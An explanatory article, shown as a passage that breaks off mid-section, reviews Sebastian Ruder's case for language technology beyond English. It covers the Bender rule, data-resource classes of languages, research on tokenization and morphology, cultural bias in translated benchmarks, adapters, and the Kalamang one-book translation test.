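# Sebastian Ruder's case for language technology beyond English, and the state of multilingual AI

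## English in language research, and the Bender rule

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies software for human language, such as spell checkers, machine translation and chatbots. People speak about 7,000 languages, but NLP researchers have worked mostly on English. Sebastian Ruder, a computer scientist, is among the better-known critics of this focus. Ruder's 2020 blog post *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English* gave five reasons for working on other languages, and Ruder has since adapted the argument to large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots.

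Ruder did a PhD at the National University of Ireland while working at a Dublin start-up. According to a talk notice from the University of Cambridge, Ruder then became a research scientist at DeepMind in London. Ruder later worked at Google, Cohere and Meta, and also writes NLP News, a newsletter about natural language processing.

### Six classes of language

About 400 languages have more than a million speakers, according to Ruder's *The State of Multilingual AI* (2022), and many languages with tens of millions of speakers have received little research attention. So speaker numbers do not explain which languages the field serves. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in two large catalogues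 of language data, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two items.

Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much labelled data and raw text each had. Labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated with the answers a system should learn. Joshi and colleagues measured it by counting datasets in the two catalogues, and measured raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages. They counted datasets rather than single examples because tasks require very different amounts of data. A competent translation model takes millions of sentence pairs, while a question-answering model takes perhaps 100,000 questions. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) later applied the same classes to 6,420 languages.

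| Class | Data | Example | Languages (Joshi and colleagues) | Speakers | Languages (Ranathunga and de Silva) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 6,134 |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost nothing labelled | Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion | 130 |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | Zulu | 19 | 300 million | 97 |
| 3 | Plenty of raw text, too little labelled | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion | 30 |
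| 4 | Raw text close to class 5, less labelled | Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | 22 |
| 5 | Much of both | English | 7 | 2.5 billion | 7 |

Ruder's 2022 post puts 88% of the world's languages in class 0 and 5% in class 1. But the 88% is a share of only the 2,485 languages that Joshi and colleagues classified, and their revised table has 8.9% in class 1. Out of all 7,000 languages, class 0 rises to nearly 96% and class 1 falls to 2%, so Ruder if anything understated the problem.

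The classes are also imprecise. The two catalogues charge for much of what they hold, which excludes researchers without money. When Ranathunga and de Silva added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Azerbaijani moved from class 1 to class 4. Class 1 had also grouped Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers, a place in Google Translate and 189 papers in the field's main archive, with Gorontalo, which has a million speakers and no papers. Wealth also seems to matter, since the number of Wikipedia articles in a language correlated moderately (0.56) with the economic output of its speakers.

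*Shoulders of Giants*, a 2024 study of openness in the field, breaks down Hugging Face resources by class and shows that the typical language in class 0, the lowest, still has none. English is an outlier even among the seven languages in class 5.

### The rule and the loop behind it

The Bender rule is named after Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Machine-learning researchers in the 2000s often called their systems language-independent because nobody had written grammar rules into them. Bender (2011) replied in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* that a method can be applied to a language without working in it.

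One of Bender's examples was a program by Dasgupta and Ng that learned to split words into roots and endings from unlabelled text. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 79.4 on English but about 66 on Turkish and Finnish. The program began by looking for roots that also stand alone as words, which verb roots do much more often in English than in Turkish or Finnish. Bender argued that such gaps arise because designers rely on their intuitions about familiar languages and then keep whatever scores well on test sets in those languages. Designers can therefore build assumptions about English into a system without intending to.

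The list of dos and don'ts at the end of Bender's paper therefore begins with stating the language under study, "even if it's English". Naming the language reminds author and reader that the technique may be specific to it, while leaving it out gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence". A paper on parsing English that omits the word "English" then appears to be about parsing in general, whereas a paper on parsing Finnish appears to be about Finnish. At a 2009 European conference, 33 of the 45 papers that studied only English never said so directly. Readers had to infer it from a citation of an English dataset, or from the participants being undergraduates at an American university.

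Few researchers took up the advice until November 2018, when Bender complained on Twitter that "natural language" is not a synonym for "English". The following spring, four colleagues independently named the practice after Bender. By June 2019 the rule had a settled wording, "Always name the language(s) you're working on", which Bender described as the bare minimum. Ruder's 2020 post includes it among its recommendations.

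In a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Bender explained why naming the language studied might matter. Reviewers treat work on other languages as "language specific" and therefore less important than the same work on English. They also mistake the best result on English for the best result on the task, and cannot judge a paper that doesn't compare its results with it. Researchers who want to publish therefore have a reason to choose English, and they build English datasets, which make English the easier choice for the next researcher. Bender traced this cycle to a belief that English is representative enough to stand for language in general, which researchers help sustain when they don't name English as the language they studied.

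To measure how often researchers follow the rule, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) read 970 papers by hand and ran classifiers over nearly 14,000 for *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*. The papers came from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's leading conferences, from 1979 to 2020, and from LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, from 2000 to 2020. In the hand-read sample, 32% of ACL papers and 8% of LREC papers should have named a language but did not. The unnamed language was always English. The ACL rate hardly changed over four decades, apart from an improvement in 2020 that may or may not be partly due to Bender's essay. Even among 110 papers that claimed a structurally diverse set of languages, four did not say which languages they had used, according to *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024).

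Bender described the reviewing half of the loop from experience, without data. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some. It counted a review comment as negatively biased if it marked a paper down for its language in a way that the paper's claims did not justify, such as demanding that a study of Korean also test on Japanese. Unearned praise for choosing a neglected language counted as positive bias. The researchers labelled 529 review passages by hand, then used a language model to classify 15,645 reviews from 2023 to 2025. Papers on other languages drew substantially more bias than English-only papers, and more of it was negative than positive. The most common form was a demand that results carry over to languages the paper had made no claims about.

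This is decent support for Bender, but Barkhordar and colleagues measured what reviewers write, and a paper can be accepted despite an unfair sentence in a review. We can still only guess how many papers the bias keeps out, or how many researchers choose to work on English because of it.

### Counting the English-only papers

Bender found that 63% of papers at ACL 2008 focused on English. *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) found that almost 70% of papers at ACL 2021 evaluated only on English. Ruder compared the two figures in a 2022 post and concluded, "10 years on, little thus seems to have changed."

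The two percentages measure different things. Bender counted each language in a paper as a separate study, so a paper that tested English and German counted twice. English accounted for 81 of 128 such studies, with translation papers tallied separately. Ruder and colleagues looked at the 461 papers presented orally at ACL 2021, out of 779 accepted, and found that 69.4% tested only on English.

ACL 2008 had 119 long papers. At most 68% of them were English-only, which would require each of the 81 English studies to be the only study in its paper. So the share did not fall between 2008 and 2021, and it may have risen. Sabrina Mielke's counts, which Bender reproduced in The Gradient, are a better basis for Ruder's remark because Mielke used one method throughout. In those counts, English figured in 87% of ACL papers in 2004, 87% in 2008, 86% in 2012 and 90% in 2016.

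Something did change, though. The field grew, and about 140 of the oral papers at ACL 2021 did something other than test on English alone, which is more than the total number of long papers in 2008. Joshi and colleagues also measured how evenly each conference spread its attention, using entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is language j's share of all language mentions in that year's papers. H is zero if every mention is of one language and grows as mentions spread across languages. It rose markedly in the 2010s at ACL and three other conferences. Papers can mention a language without testing on it, and those that leave English unnamed make the spread look wider than it is. But Ducel and colleagues found that the practice of leaving English unnamed stayed roughly constant at ACL, so it is unlikely to explain the rise. Most likely, English kept its share while research on other languages came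 to cover more of them.

The average share of English-only papers, 69.4%, includes the track for translation and multilingual work, where, as one would expect, no paper was English-only. Without that track's 58 papers, the share is about 79%. It was 90.5% in dialogue systems and 100% in sentiment analysis, although people express sentiment differently in different languages. Even among papers that presented new datasets and tests, which later research builds on, it was 77%.

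Ruder and colleagues attribute this to what they call square one bias. Researchers share an idea of the standard experiment, which is to train a standard model on labelled English data and maximise accuracy. When they depart from it, they usually do so in only one direction, such as more languages, fairness, efficiency or interpretability (explaining why a model gives the output it does). Only 6.1% of the papers contributed in two or more of these directions, and fewer than 1% combined any two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability. Most of what the field knows about fairness is therefore about fairness in English, and a paper can follow the Bender rule without changing that.

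More recent evidence is thinner. *Revealing Trends in Datasets from the 2022 ACL and EMNLP Conferences* (2024) reports that most new datasets there contained English text, and English still overwhelmingly dominated the papers from 2023 to 2025 in Barkhordar and colleagues' hand-labelled sample. Neither finding gives the share of papers that studied only English. Nobody appears to have repeated the ACL 2021 count for a conference held since chatbots took over the field, so "little seems to have changed" is a fair verdict up to 2021, but whether it still holds is an open question.

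### A year without English

Anders Søgaard, one of Ruder's co-authors on square one bias, drew a more drastic conclusion from the same numbers. In *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, Søgaard (2022) started from the premise that language technology mainly serves people who are already well off, and that this inequality reinforces itself. In a small simulation, Søgaard gave a product 55 initial users, only five of them from a disadvantaged group, and let each group grow in proportion to how well the product worked for it. The gap in accuracy widened over time. Because the data were synthetic, the simulation only illustrates the mechanism.

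Søgaard then responded to the usual excuses. One is that researchers use English because the data exist. Søgaard replied that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, needed 40 gigabytes of text, and that at least the hundred biggest languages have that much. Another is that laboratories may study what they like, to which Søgaard replied that ethics rules already limit what conferences accept. Søgaard accepted only special need as a justification for unequal treatment.

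Søgaard borrowed his proposed remedies from climate policy. Conferences could cap the number of English papers and let laboratories trade their quotas, or they could tax such papers through higher fees or lower review scores. The simplest option, modeled on car-free Sundays, was for ACL or all the main conferences to reject every paper on English models without review for one year. Søgaard thought this would cause little disruption because NLP researchers adapt quickly and would switch datasets, annotate some new ones and carry on.

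Søgaard anticipated two of the objections. One was that authors could machine-translate an English dataset and submit the result. Søgaard replied that native datasets often exist and that researchers know the faults of translated ones. The other was that a lost year might hurt doctoral students more than their professors. Søgaard suggested allowing each institution a limited number of English papers to help these students.

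A harder objection, based on the table of classes, is that a researcher barred from English for twelve months will pick the next most convenient language, which means German or Chinese, not Warlpiri. Søgaard's point about 40 gigabytes holds for a hundred languages but leaves out the thousands in class 0. The ban would also require conferences to judge a paper by its language before its merits, which Barkhordar and colleagues criticise reviewers for doing. It would bind academics far more than companies, although the inequality that worries Søgaard reaches people mostly through products. The conferences did not adopt the idea, and they reviewed English-only papers as usual in 2023 and after. The proposal still has some force as a provocation, because the milder measures Søgaard mentions, special conference tracks and prizes for linguistic diversity, had not visibly changed the English share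 by the time of writing.

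## Ruder's five reasons to work on other languages

Ruder gives five reasons in his 2020 post. The societal reason is about people who lack technology in their own language. The linguistic and machine-learning reasons are about the quality of models, the cultural reason is about the norms models absorb, and the cognitive reason rests on a comparison with children.

### Access and language shift

Ruder starts from the premise that the language people speak determines their access to information, education and other people. Only a few hundred languages appear on the web. Many others lack a spell checker or even a keyboard layout, especially those without a long written tradition. Researchers tend to treat a widely spoken language as uniform, so their systems work less well for people with a regional dialect or accent. Italy alone has around 34 regional languages and dialects.

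The evidence for these harms is good. In 2022, companies offered speech recognition and machine translation in about 100 language varieties. Keyboards and spell checkers, which are much easier to build, were available in perhaps 1,000 to 1,500.

The number of people this excludes is harder to estimate. In a 2021 talk, *Challenges and Opportunities in Multilingual Evaluation*, Ruder put it at more than three billion. The table by Joshi and colleagues gives 3.4 billion speakers for classes 0 to 3, but 2.3 billion without class 3. That class includes Indonesian, Ukrainian and Hebrew, which have plenty of text online, so "excluded" may be too strong a word for their speakers.

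Ruder also predicted that poor support "may" drive speakers towards better-supported languages and so endanger their own. Joshi and colleagues likewise wrote that it "could" draw people away from class 0 languages. Neither offered data. The mechanism is plausible, because many speakers of small languages also speak a larger one and can switch to whichever works on their phone. In The Gradient, Bender made the converse point that even basic tools raise a language's value and can help to maintain it. But schooling, migration and government policy also push people to change language, so isolating the effect of technology would require comparing similar communities with and without such tools. The societal case does not depend on the prediction, since people who cannot type in their own language are already worse off.

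### Grammar that English lacks

Ruder's second reason is that English and other well-resourced languages are unrepresentative. Many of them are Indo-European and have relatively little morphology, the structure inside words. English uses word order and separate words to express much of what other languages express with endings. As evidence, Ruder cites the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 192 typological features (structural properties that vary between languages). Each feature has 5.93 categories on average, and 48% of all categories occur only in classes 0 to 2.

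The figure matches its source. Joshi and colleagues found 549 of 1,139 categories in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5. Its meaning is easier to see from a single feature. The atlas's chapter on word order, Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, sorts 1,376 languages into seven categories:

| Dominant order | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object-verb | 564 | Japanese |
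| Subject-verb-object | 488 | English |
| No dominant order | 189 | German |
| Verb-subject-object | 95 | Cebuano |
| Verb-object-subject | 25 | Nias |
| Object-verb-subject | 11 | Hixkaryana |
| Object-subject-verb | 4 | Nadëb |

English, Japanese and German are in class 5 and Cebuano is in class 3, so the better-resourced languages cover the first four categories. The four object-subject-verb languages, spoken in Venezuela, Brazil, Australia and Indonesia, are all small, so that category counts towards the 48%. The other two rare orders may count as well. Together, the three rare orders make up 43% of this feature's categories but only 3% of its languages. The 48% is a share of categories, and many of those categories may be very rare.

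The comparison is also lopsided, with 53 languages in classes 3 to 5 and 2,432 in classes 0 to 2. Any set of 53 languages would lack many rare categories, and Joshi and colleagues do not report how many a random 53 would lack. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the well-resourced languages lack these categories because they are unusually alike or just because there are so few of them.

The design of the atlas also affects the count of missing categories. Its chapter on negation, Dryer's *Position of Negative Morpheme With Respect to Subject, Object, and Verb*, covers the subject in 25 maps, some of which present the same facts in different ways. The four features with the most missing categories all come from this chapter and account for 89 of the 549. One of them covers only 38 languages but has 23 missing categories.

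*The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP* (2023) also criticises the atlas for generally assigning each language to a single category. Grambank, a newer database, records which word orders are possible in a language. The atlas lists German, for example, as having no dominant order. Dryer notes that German also allows sentences with the object first and the subject last, but the atlas's categories hide this pattern in German text.

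Joshi and colleagues offer some evidence that unfamiliar grammar hurts performance. When a multilingual system had to match English sentences with their translations, its error rate was 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic, a related language. Amharic has nine features with categories missing from the better-resourced languages, while Arabic has none. But Arabic also has far more data, which may partly explain the gap. And among Joshi and colleagues' four example languages, Breton had the fewest such features (seven) but the highest error rate (84%). These results are therefore weak evidence that missing categories cause errors. Ruder's broader point, that English doesn't represent all languages well, doesn't depend on them.

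### Whether grammar or data makes a language hard

In his machine-learning argument, Ruder takes up Bender's point that a system can carry unintended assumptions about English. The classic example is the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the few words before it. This suits English, where word order is fairly fixed and each word has few forms. In a language with freer order and many forms per word, most sequences are rare, so the model has few examples of each to learn from.

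Today's language models use a tokenizer to split text into the units they process. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokenizer then keeps frequent words whole and splits rare words into pieces.

Tokenizers can split Turkish words in ways that obscure their meaning. A single Turkish root may have millions of forms, so most of them will not fit whole in a tokenizer's vocabulary. The word *arabaları*, "the cars" as the object of a verb, consists of *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object marker). A tokenizer might split it into *araba/lar/ı*, which separates the meaningful parts correctly. It might also produce *araba/ları*, which fuses the two endings, or in principle *arab/aları*, in which no piece means "car", because it merges pieces by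 frequency rather than meaning. Ruder lists this mismatch between tokens and meaningful parts as one way neural models fail to account for complex morphology.

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, tested whether the mismatch causes the worse performance. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string together endings with one meaning each, with fusional languages, which pack several meanings into one ending. They first confirmed a performance gap between the two groups. Among 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, those for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, meaning they predicted text less well, even when trained on the same number of tokens.

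Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations:

- **Badly placed cuts.** Tokenizers found the relevant boundary in 66% of test words in agglutinative languages and 53% in fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Better cuts did not go with lower perplexity either.
- **Inefficient tokenizers.** Agglutinative texts came out 3.5% longer in tokens, but length had no relation to perplexity. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, against 10% for language type.
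- **Too little data.** The standard text encoding uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for a Khmer character. With differences between the languages themselves, this means that the same content can take up to five times as many bytes as in English. Datasets that look equal in size can therefore hold unequal amounts of content.

To test the data explanation, Arnett and Bergen used a second set of models, Goldfish, whose developers had scaled the training text to correct for the difference in bytes. The remaining gap, an average perplexity of 144 versus 133, was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that a language's morphological type does not make it harder for a model.

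Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, disputed this. The Goldfish comparison changed the vocabulary size, the training text and the set of languages along with the scaling, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three tests. The score for well-placed cuts checks only the boundary after the stem, so *araba/ları* gets a perfect score. Perplexities are hard to compare between languages, since two equally good English translations of one Spanish sentence can have different perplexities.

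Poelman and colleagues proposed a cleaner test that compares pairs of models for the same language, differing only in whether their training text is scaled. They also suggested that grammar could matter in another way, because agglutinative languages allow a wider variety of tokens to follow a given token, which should make the next one harder to predict. Their measure of this variety was 2.1 for English and between 6.3 and 7.1 for Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian. They have not shown that it predicts how well models perform.

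These objections are sound, and a p-value of 0.077 doesn't prove that the gap is gone. But the objections don't establish that grammar causes it. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) side more with Arnett and Bergen in their survey of this research, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*. They conclude that gaps often shrink once researchers equalise how text is cut, encoded and sampled, and that morphology matters mainly through its interaction with those choices. The survey cites Arnett and Bergen for part of this, so it is only partly independent support.

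In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, including Arnett, compared 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. Average scores within a language varied by 4.5 percentage points, and scores on one benchmark varied by 46. But across 159 models and nine languages, no measure of tokenizer quality, including how well the cuts match the morphology, reliably predicted performance, so it is still unclear which properties of a tokenizer matter.

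Ruder's complaint about byte-pair encoding and morphology looks weaker than it did in 2020, but his general claim survives, because a text encoding that takes fewer bytes for English is also a design choice that favours English. Ruder called for "language-aware approaches", but if data and encoding are the main problem, more text and a fairer way of measuring it would probably help more than designs tailored to particular grammars.

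The other half of the machine-learning argument is about how much data methods need. By 2020, models had matched human scores on many English benchmarks, using thousands of labelled examples and millions of unlabelled ones. Ruder argued that the field had come to favour methods that work only with that much data, which most languages lack. In an interview with Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for labelling data, Ruder gave the example of multilingual BERT, an early Google model trained on about 100 languages. It can infer something about a new language in Latin script from words that resemble ones in its training data. If the script is also new, it does no better than chance. That failure comes from missing data, regardless of the language's grammar, so this half of the argument does not depend on how the dispute over morphology is resolved.

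### Whose common sense

Ruder's fourth reason is that text reflects the common sense and values of the people who wrote it. For instance, societies differ in which goods people may take without asking, such as salt in a restaurant, and in which topics are taboo. A system trained only on Western English text might converse well with Westerners but blunder with everyone else. Ruder thought that values mattered less while systems did simple jobs such as sorting text, but would matter more once systems made complex decisions.

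*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which Ruder co-wrote, provides a partial test. MMLU is a widely used English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and developers often translate it to evaluate models in other languages. About 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of its questions and found that 28% required cultural or regional knowledge or familiarity with a dialect. Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and about three quarters of the questions on Western culture concerned the United States. One set of questions requires moral judgements based on "moral standards in the US", so a model tested in Yoruba still has to apply American norms for these questions.

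Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages. An average of 5.7 ranks per language changed on the culturally sensitive questions, and 3.4 on the rest, compared with the ranking on all the reviewed questions. This suggests that cultural content affects which model looks best, but the two groups of questions also differ in subject. The sensitive questions are 56% humanities and 3% science and mathematics, while the others are 10% humanities and 45% science and mathematics. A model that is good at the humanities would rise on the sensitive questions even if culture played no part.

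The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the baseline, so rankings on them would stay close to the baseline rankings anyway. The contrast was also largest in high-resource languages (6.8 changes against 3.3) and nearly vanished in low-resource ones (3.7 against 3.3), where one might have expected culture to matter most.

Singh and colleagues show that an American test translated into another language is still an American test. This supports Ruder's point about common knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about values, because MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge and has too few questions about African, Asian or Latin American cultures to show much about how a model handles them. The 14 models also date from 2024 or earlier.

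### The comparison with children

Ruder's cognitive reason is that children can learn any human language to about the same level of understanding. He concluded that models with human-level understanding should be just as consistent across languages.

The premise is broadly right. Arnett and Bergen report that how fully adults have acquired their language does not depend on its morphological type. Children pick up complex morphology earlier when it is regular and transparent. Shani and colleagues add that the age at which children acquire particular constructions varies from language to language, but with no overall ranking of easy and hard languages.

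The conclusion does not follow so easily, because a child learns one language or a few, each from years of speech and shared experience, while a multilingual model learns a hundred or more from text alone, with very unequal amounts for each. Even children learn to read at different speeds in different writing systems. Human-level understanding also doesn't require knowing many languages, since someone who speaks perfect English and no Finnish already has it. The cognitive reason is therefore mostly a statement of the goal, but it is useful as an argument in one way. If no language is inherently harder for people, then a gap between models is a reason to examine the data and the design before attributing it to the language. Comparing single-language models trained on equal amounts of content, as Arnett and Bergen tried to do, is about the closest match to children's situation.

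### The six recommendations

The post ends with advice to researchers. Its most demanding recommendation is that those creating a new dataset reserve half their annotation budget for a dataset of the same size in another language. For a test set, this sacrifices little precision. Cutting 1,000 questions to 500 widens the margin of error for a model that scores around 50% from about 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points, but the researcher learns whether the result holds in a second language. Halving a training set may do more harm, since the model then has less to learn from.

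Ruder does not say which second language to choose, so this rule has the same weakness as Søgaard's ban, which is that German would satisfy it. A separate recommendation, to estimate how diverse the chosen languages are, partly fills this gap. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* reports that most papers do not justify their choice of languages. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) offers two algorithms for selecting languages, which gave a more realistic picture of how well results generalise than choosing languages for convenience.

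Ruder also advises researchers to evaluate their models on the same task in a different language. The cheapest way is to translate an English test, but Global MMLU shows the limits of this approach. Its reviewers edited 37% of the machine translations they checked, and better wording does not remove the American content. A translated test can therefore address Ruder's linguistic reason for working on other languages without addressing his cultural one.

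Two of Ruder's recommendations take almost no effort: following the Bender rule, and stating which signals and assumptions a model relies on and which of them are specific to the language. His last recommendation is to work on methods for low-resource languages.

All six leave the decision to individual researchers. Joshi and colleagues also wanted conferences to ask, on submission and review forms, whether a method extends to a range of languages. They preferred this to special tracks, which they feared would marginalise low-resource languages further. But Barkhordar and colleagues later found that reviewers already ask for results in more languages when a paper studies a language other than English, so conferences would need to apply the question to English-only papers first.

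## How Ruder revised the case for large language models

Ruder's 2020 post was mainly about which languages researchers choose to study. By 2022 the field had turned to very large models that only a few organisations could afford to train, and in *The State of Multilingual AI* Ruder looked at how developers build them. Ruder kept much of the earlier argument, including the language divide, the unrepresentative grammar of well-resourced languages and the Western slant of datasets, but dropped the comparison with children. Ruder also identified problems in the models themselves and proposed remedies for scarce data, scarce computing power and unfamiliar grammar.

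### English-centred models and the curse of multilinguality

Ruder sorted recent models by how much of their training text was not English. Some, such as XLM-RoBERTa, were trained on about 100 languages, while others, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, were trained mostly on English. The English-centred models had grown much larger but not much more multilingual. They could translate between well-resourced languages, but they worked best when users first translated their input into English, and PaLM performed poorly at writing summaries in other languages. Apart from BLOOM, a large open model from the BigScience collaboration, multilinguality in the newest models "remains a side-effect rather than a key design criterion".

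Developers who did want to support many languages ran into the curse of multilinguality: quality per language falls as a model covers more languages. A model stores what it learns in a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All its languages share these parameters, so each added language leaves less capacity for the rest. Training on related languages offsets some of this loss, because what a model learns in one can help in another. A larger model has more capacity but costs more to train and run.

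That cost matters because computing power is scarce in many places where people speak under-represented languages. In many countries even top universities have few of the processors needed to train models, and mobile data tends to be more expensive there. None of the five original reasons was about computing power.

Ruder's remedy was to adapt existing models cheaply, for example with adapters, small layers that researchers insert into a finished model. In a 2020 design by Pfeiffer and colleagues, the procedure runs as follows:

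1. Take a trained multilingual model and freeze its parameters.
2. Insert an adapter into each layer. It turns the layer's output *h*, a list of numbers, into *h* + *U f*(*D h*). The matrix *D* shrinks the list, *f* is a simple non-linear function, and *U* expands the list to its old length.
3. Train only the adapters, on text in one language, by hiding words and having the model predict them. Repeat for each language.
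4. Train a separate set of adapters for a task, such as finding names in text, on labelled English data with the English adapters in place.
5. Replace the English adapters with those of another language and keep the task adapters.

If *h* has 768 numbers and *D* shrinks it to 48, the two matrices hold 2 × 768 × 48 = 73,728 numbers. A twelve-layer model then needs fewer than a million new parameters per language, compared with hundreds of millions in the full model. Each language has its own adapters, so adding a language doesn't reduce the capacity available to the others, which avoids the curse. The method also works for languages absent from the original training data, but step 3 still requires text, and most languages in class 0 have almost none.

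### A limit on the bitter lesson

Ruder's answer to unfamiliar grammar was specialisation. This goes against the computer scientist Rich Sutton's well-known "bitter lesson" that general methods that improve with more computation end up beating methods that rely on human expertise. Ruder did not dispute this, but pointed out that most under-represented languages lack the data and computation these methods need. For them it is reasonable to build in some knowledge of the language.

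One candidate is tone, which about 80% of African languages use but researchers have largely ignored. In Yorùbá, it distinguishes *igba* (200), *ìgbà* (time) and *igbá* (calabash). Ruder also suggested models for groups of related languages, and tokenizers that follow the structure of words. KinyaBERT, a model for Kinyarwanda, goes further by taking each word's stem and affixes as input along with the text.

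This claim is more modest than the 2020 call for "language-aware approaches", because the case for treating a language specially weakens if data and computation become plentiful for it. The suggested tokenizer built around word structure may not help much, since the evidence that word structure itself causes poor performance is weak. Pooling related languages is more likely to help because it directly addresses the shortage of data.

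### Data in other formats

Many multilingual datasets are translations of English ones. Ruder objected to them in 2022, partly because translated text differs from text that people write from scratch. Models trained on translations can learn these quirks and then score too well on translated tests. Text collected automatically from the web can be unreliable too. In an audit of CCAligned, a collection of sentence pairs gathered this way, fewer than half the sentences were correct in 19 of 20 languages. Ruder wanted data that reflects speakers' own lives and serves practical uses such as health, education and disaster relief.

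Ruder also noted that languages with little web text can still have other data. Lexicons cover around 5,700 languages and the Bible is available in about 1,600, while radio broadcasts and undigitised books hold more data. Ruder gave this idea more prominence in *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs* (NLP News, December 2023), which treated multilingual work as one of several fields short of data, alongside law and medicine. He expected that even English would soon be short of data too, because the largest models were running out of web text. Daan van Esch, Ruder and colleagues made the case in more detail in 2024, describing online sources that cover thousands of languages.

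Part of the scarcity, then, is a matter of format, and scanning, transcription and speech models can reduce it. It is hard to say by how much, because coverage figures don't show how little material there can be for each language. In *True Zero-shot MT*, a 2024 NLP News post on translating languages that a model has never seen, Ruder mentions that many word lists in PanLex, a large lexical database, contain little more than the numbers from one to ten.

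### The Kalamang test

The same post discusses a test that uses such material, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). It covers Kalamang, an endangered language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Garrett Tanzer, the linguist Eline Visser and colleagues created the test with the Kalamang-speaking community's permission. The model's prompt contains Visser's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences paired with English translations. The model must then translate new sentences without further training.

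For the human comparison, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the internet for reference. Every model in the original study did worse, and the best of them was Anthropic's Claude 2. In February 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, came close to Tanzer's level.

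"Human level" here means the level of one learner, Tanzer, who did not speak the language. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) also point out that each translation direction had only 50 test sentences, mostly short and easy, and that Tanzer could learn from them while translating them. In Google's evaluation, Tanzer also rated both the human and the model translations.

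They mainly wanted to know what the model had learned from, so they split the grammar into translated examples (sentences and word pairs) and explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
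| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. Adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and lowered the score into English by 0.3. Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary, because scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the prompt. That may also be why the explanations alone doubled the score into Kalamang. When the researchers laid out the example sentences more cleanly, with word-by-word glosses, the whole book's advantage over the examples shrank to 0.7 points. For Guarani, in which the model already had some ability, adding a whole grammar lowered the score for translation into the language from 26.6 to 22.2.

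Ruder had said that Gemini's result needed a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset. Aycock and colleagues made that comparison by training a small translation model on the book's example sentences for an hour on a single processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, level with Gemini's score with the whole book, but only 28.6 translating into English.

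More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, so a model that could learn from grammatical explanation would have been a large step forward. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence of such a model. Their result still supports Ruder's point about neglected formats, because the useful sentences were in the book, but it weakens the idea that a model can study grammar. It also concerns a 2024 model, so it does not establish a limit for later ones. Researchers still use Kalamang, now often to test how well models absorb long documents, as in *Cartridges* and *SIEVE* (2026).

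In the Kalamang post, Ruder also returned to the comparison with human learners but changed it. He wrote that a child's way of learning a first language, through interaction and physical experience, is hard to replicate, and that an adult learning a second language from a book is a closer match. Even this comparison has limits, because people usually learn such tasks more efficiently when someone explains the examples, while Gemini did about as well without explanations.

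### Twenty-three languages and the price of a token

Ruder led the multilingual team at Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and could make multilinguality a design criterion. He described the resulting model in *Command R+* (NLP News, 2024). It has 104 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Cohere trained it on 23 languages and focused on ten "of global business": English, French, Spanish, Italian, German, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Arabic.

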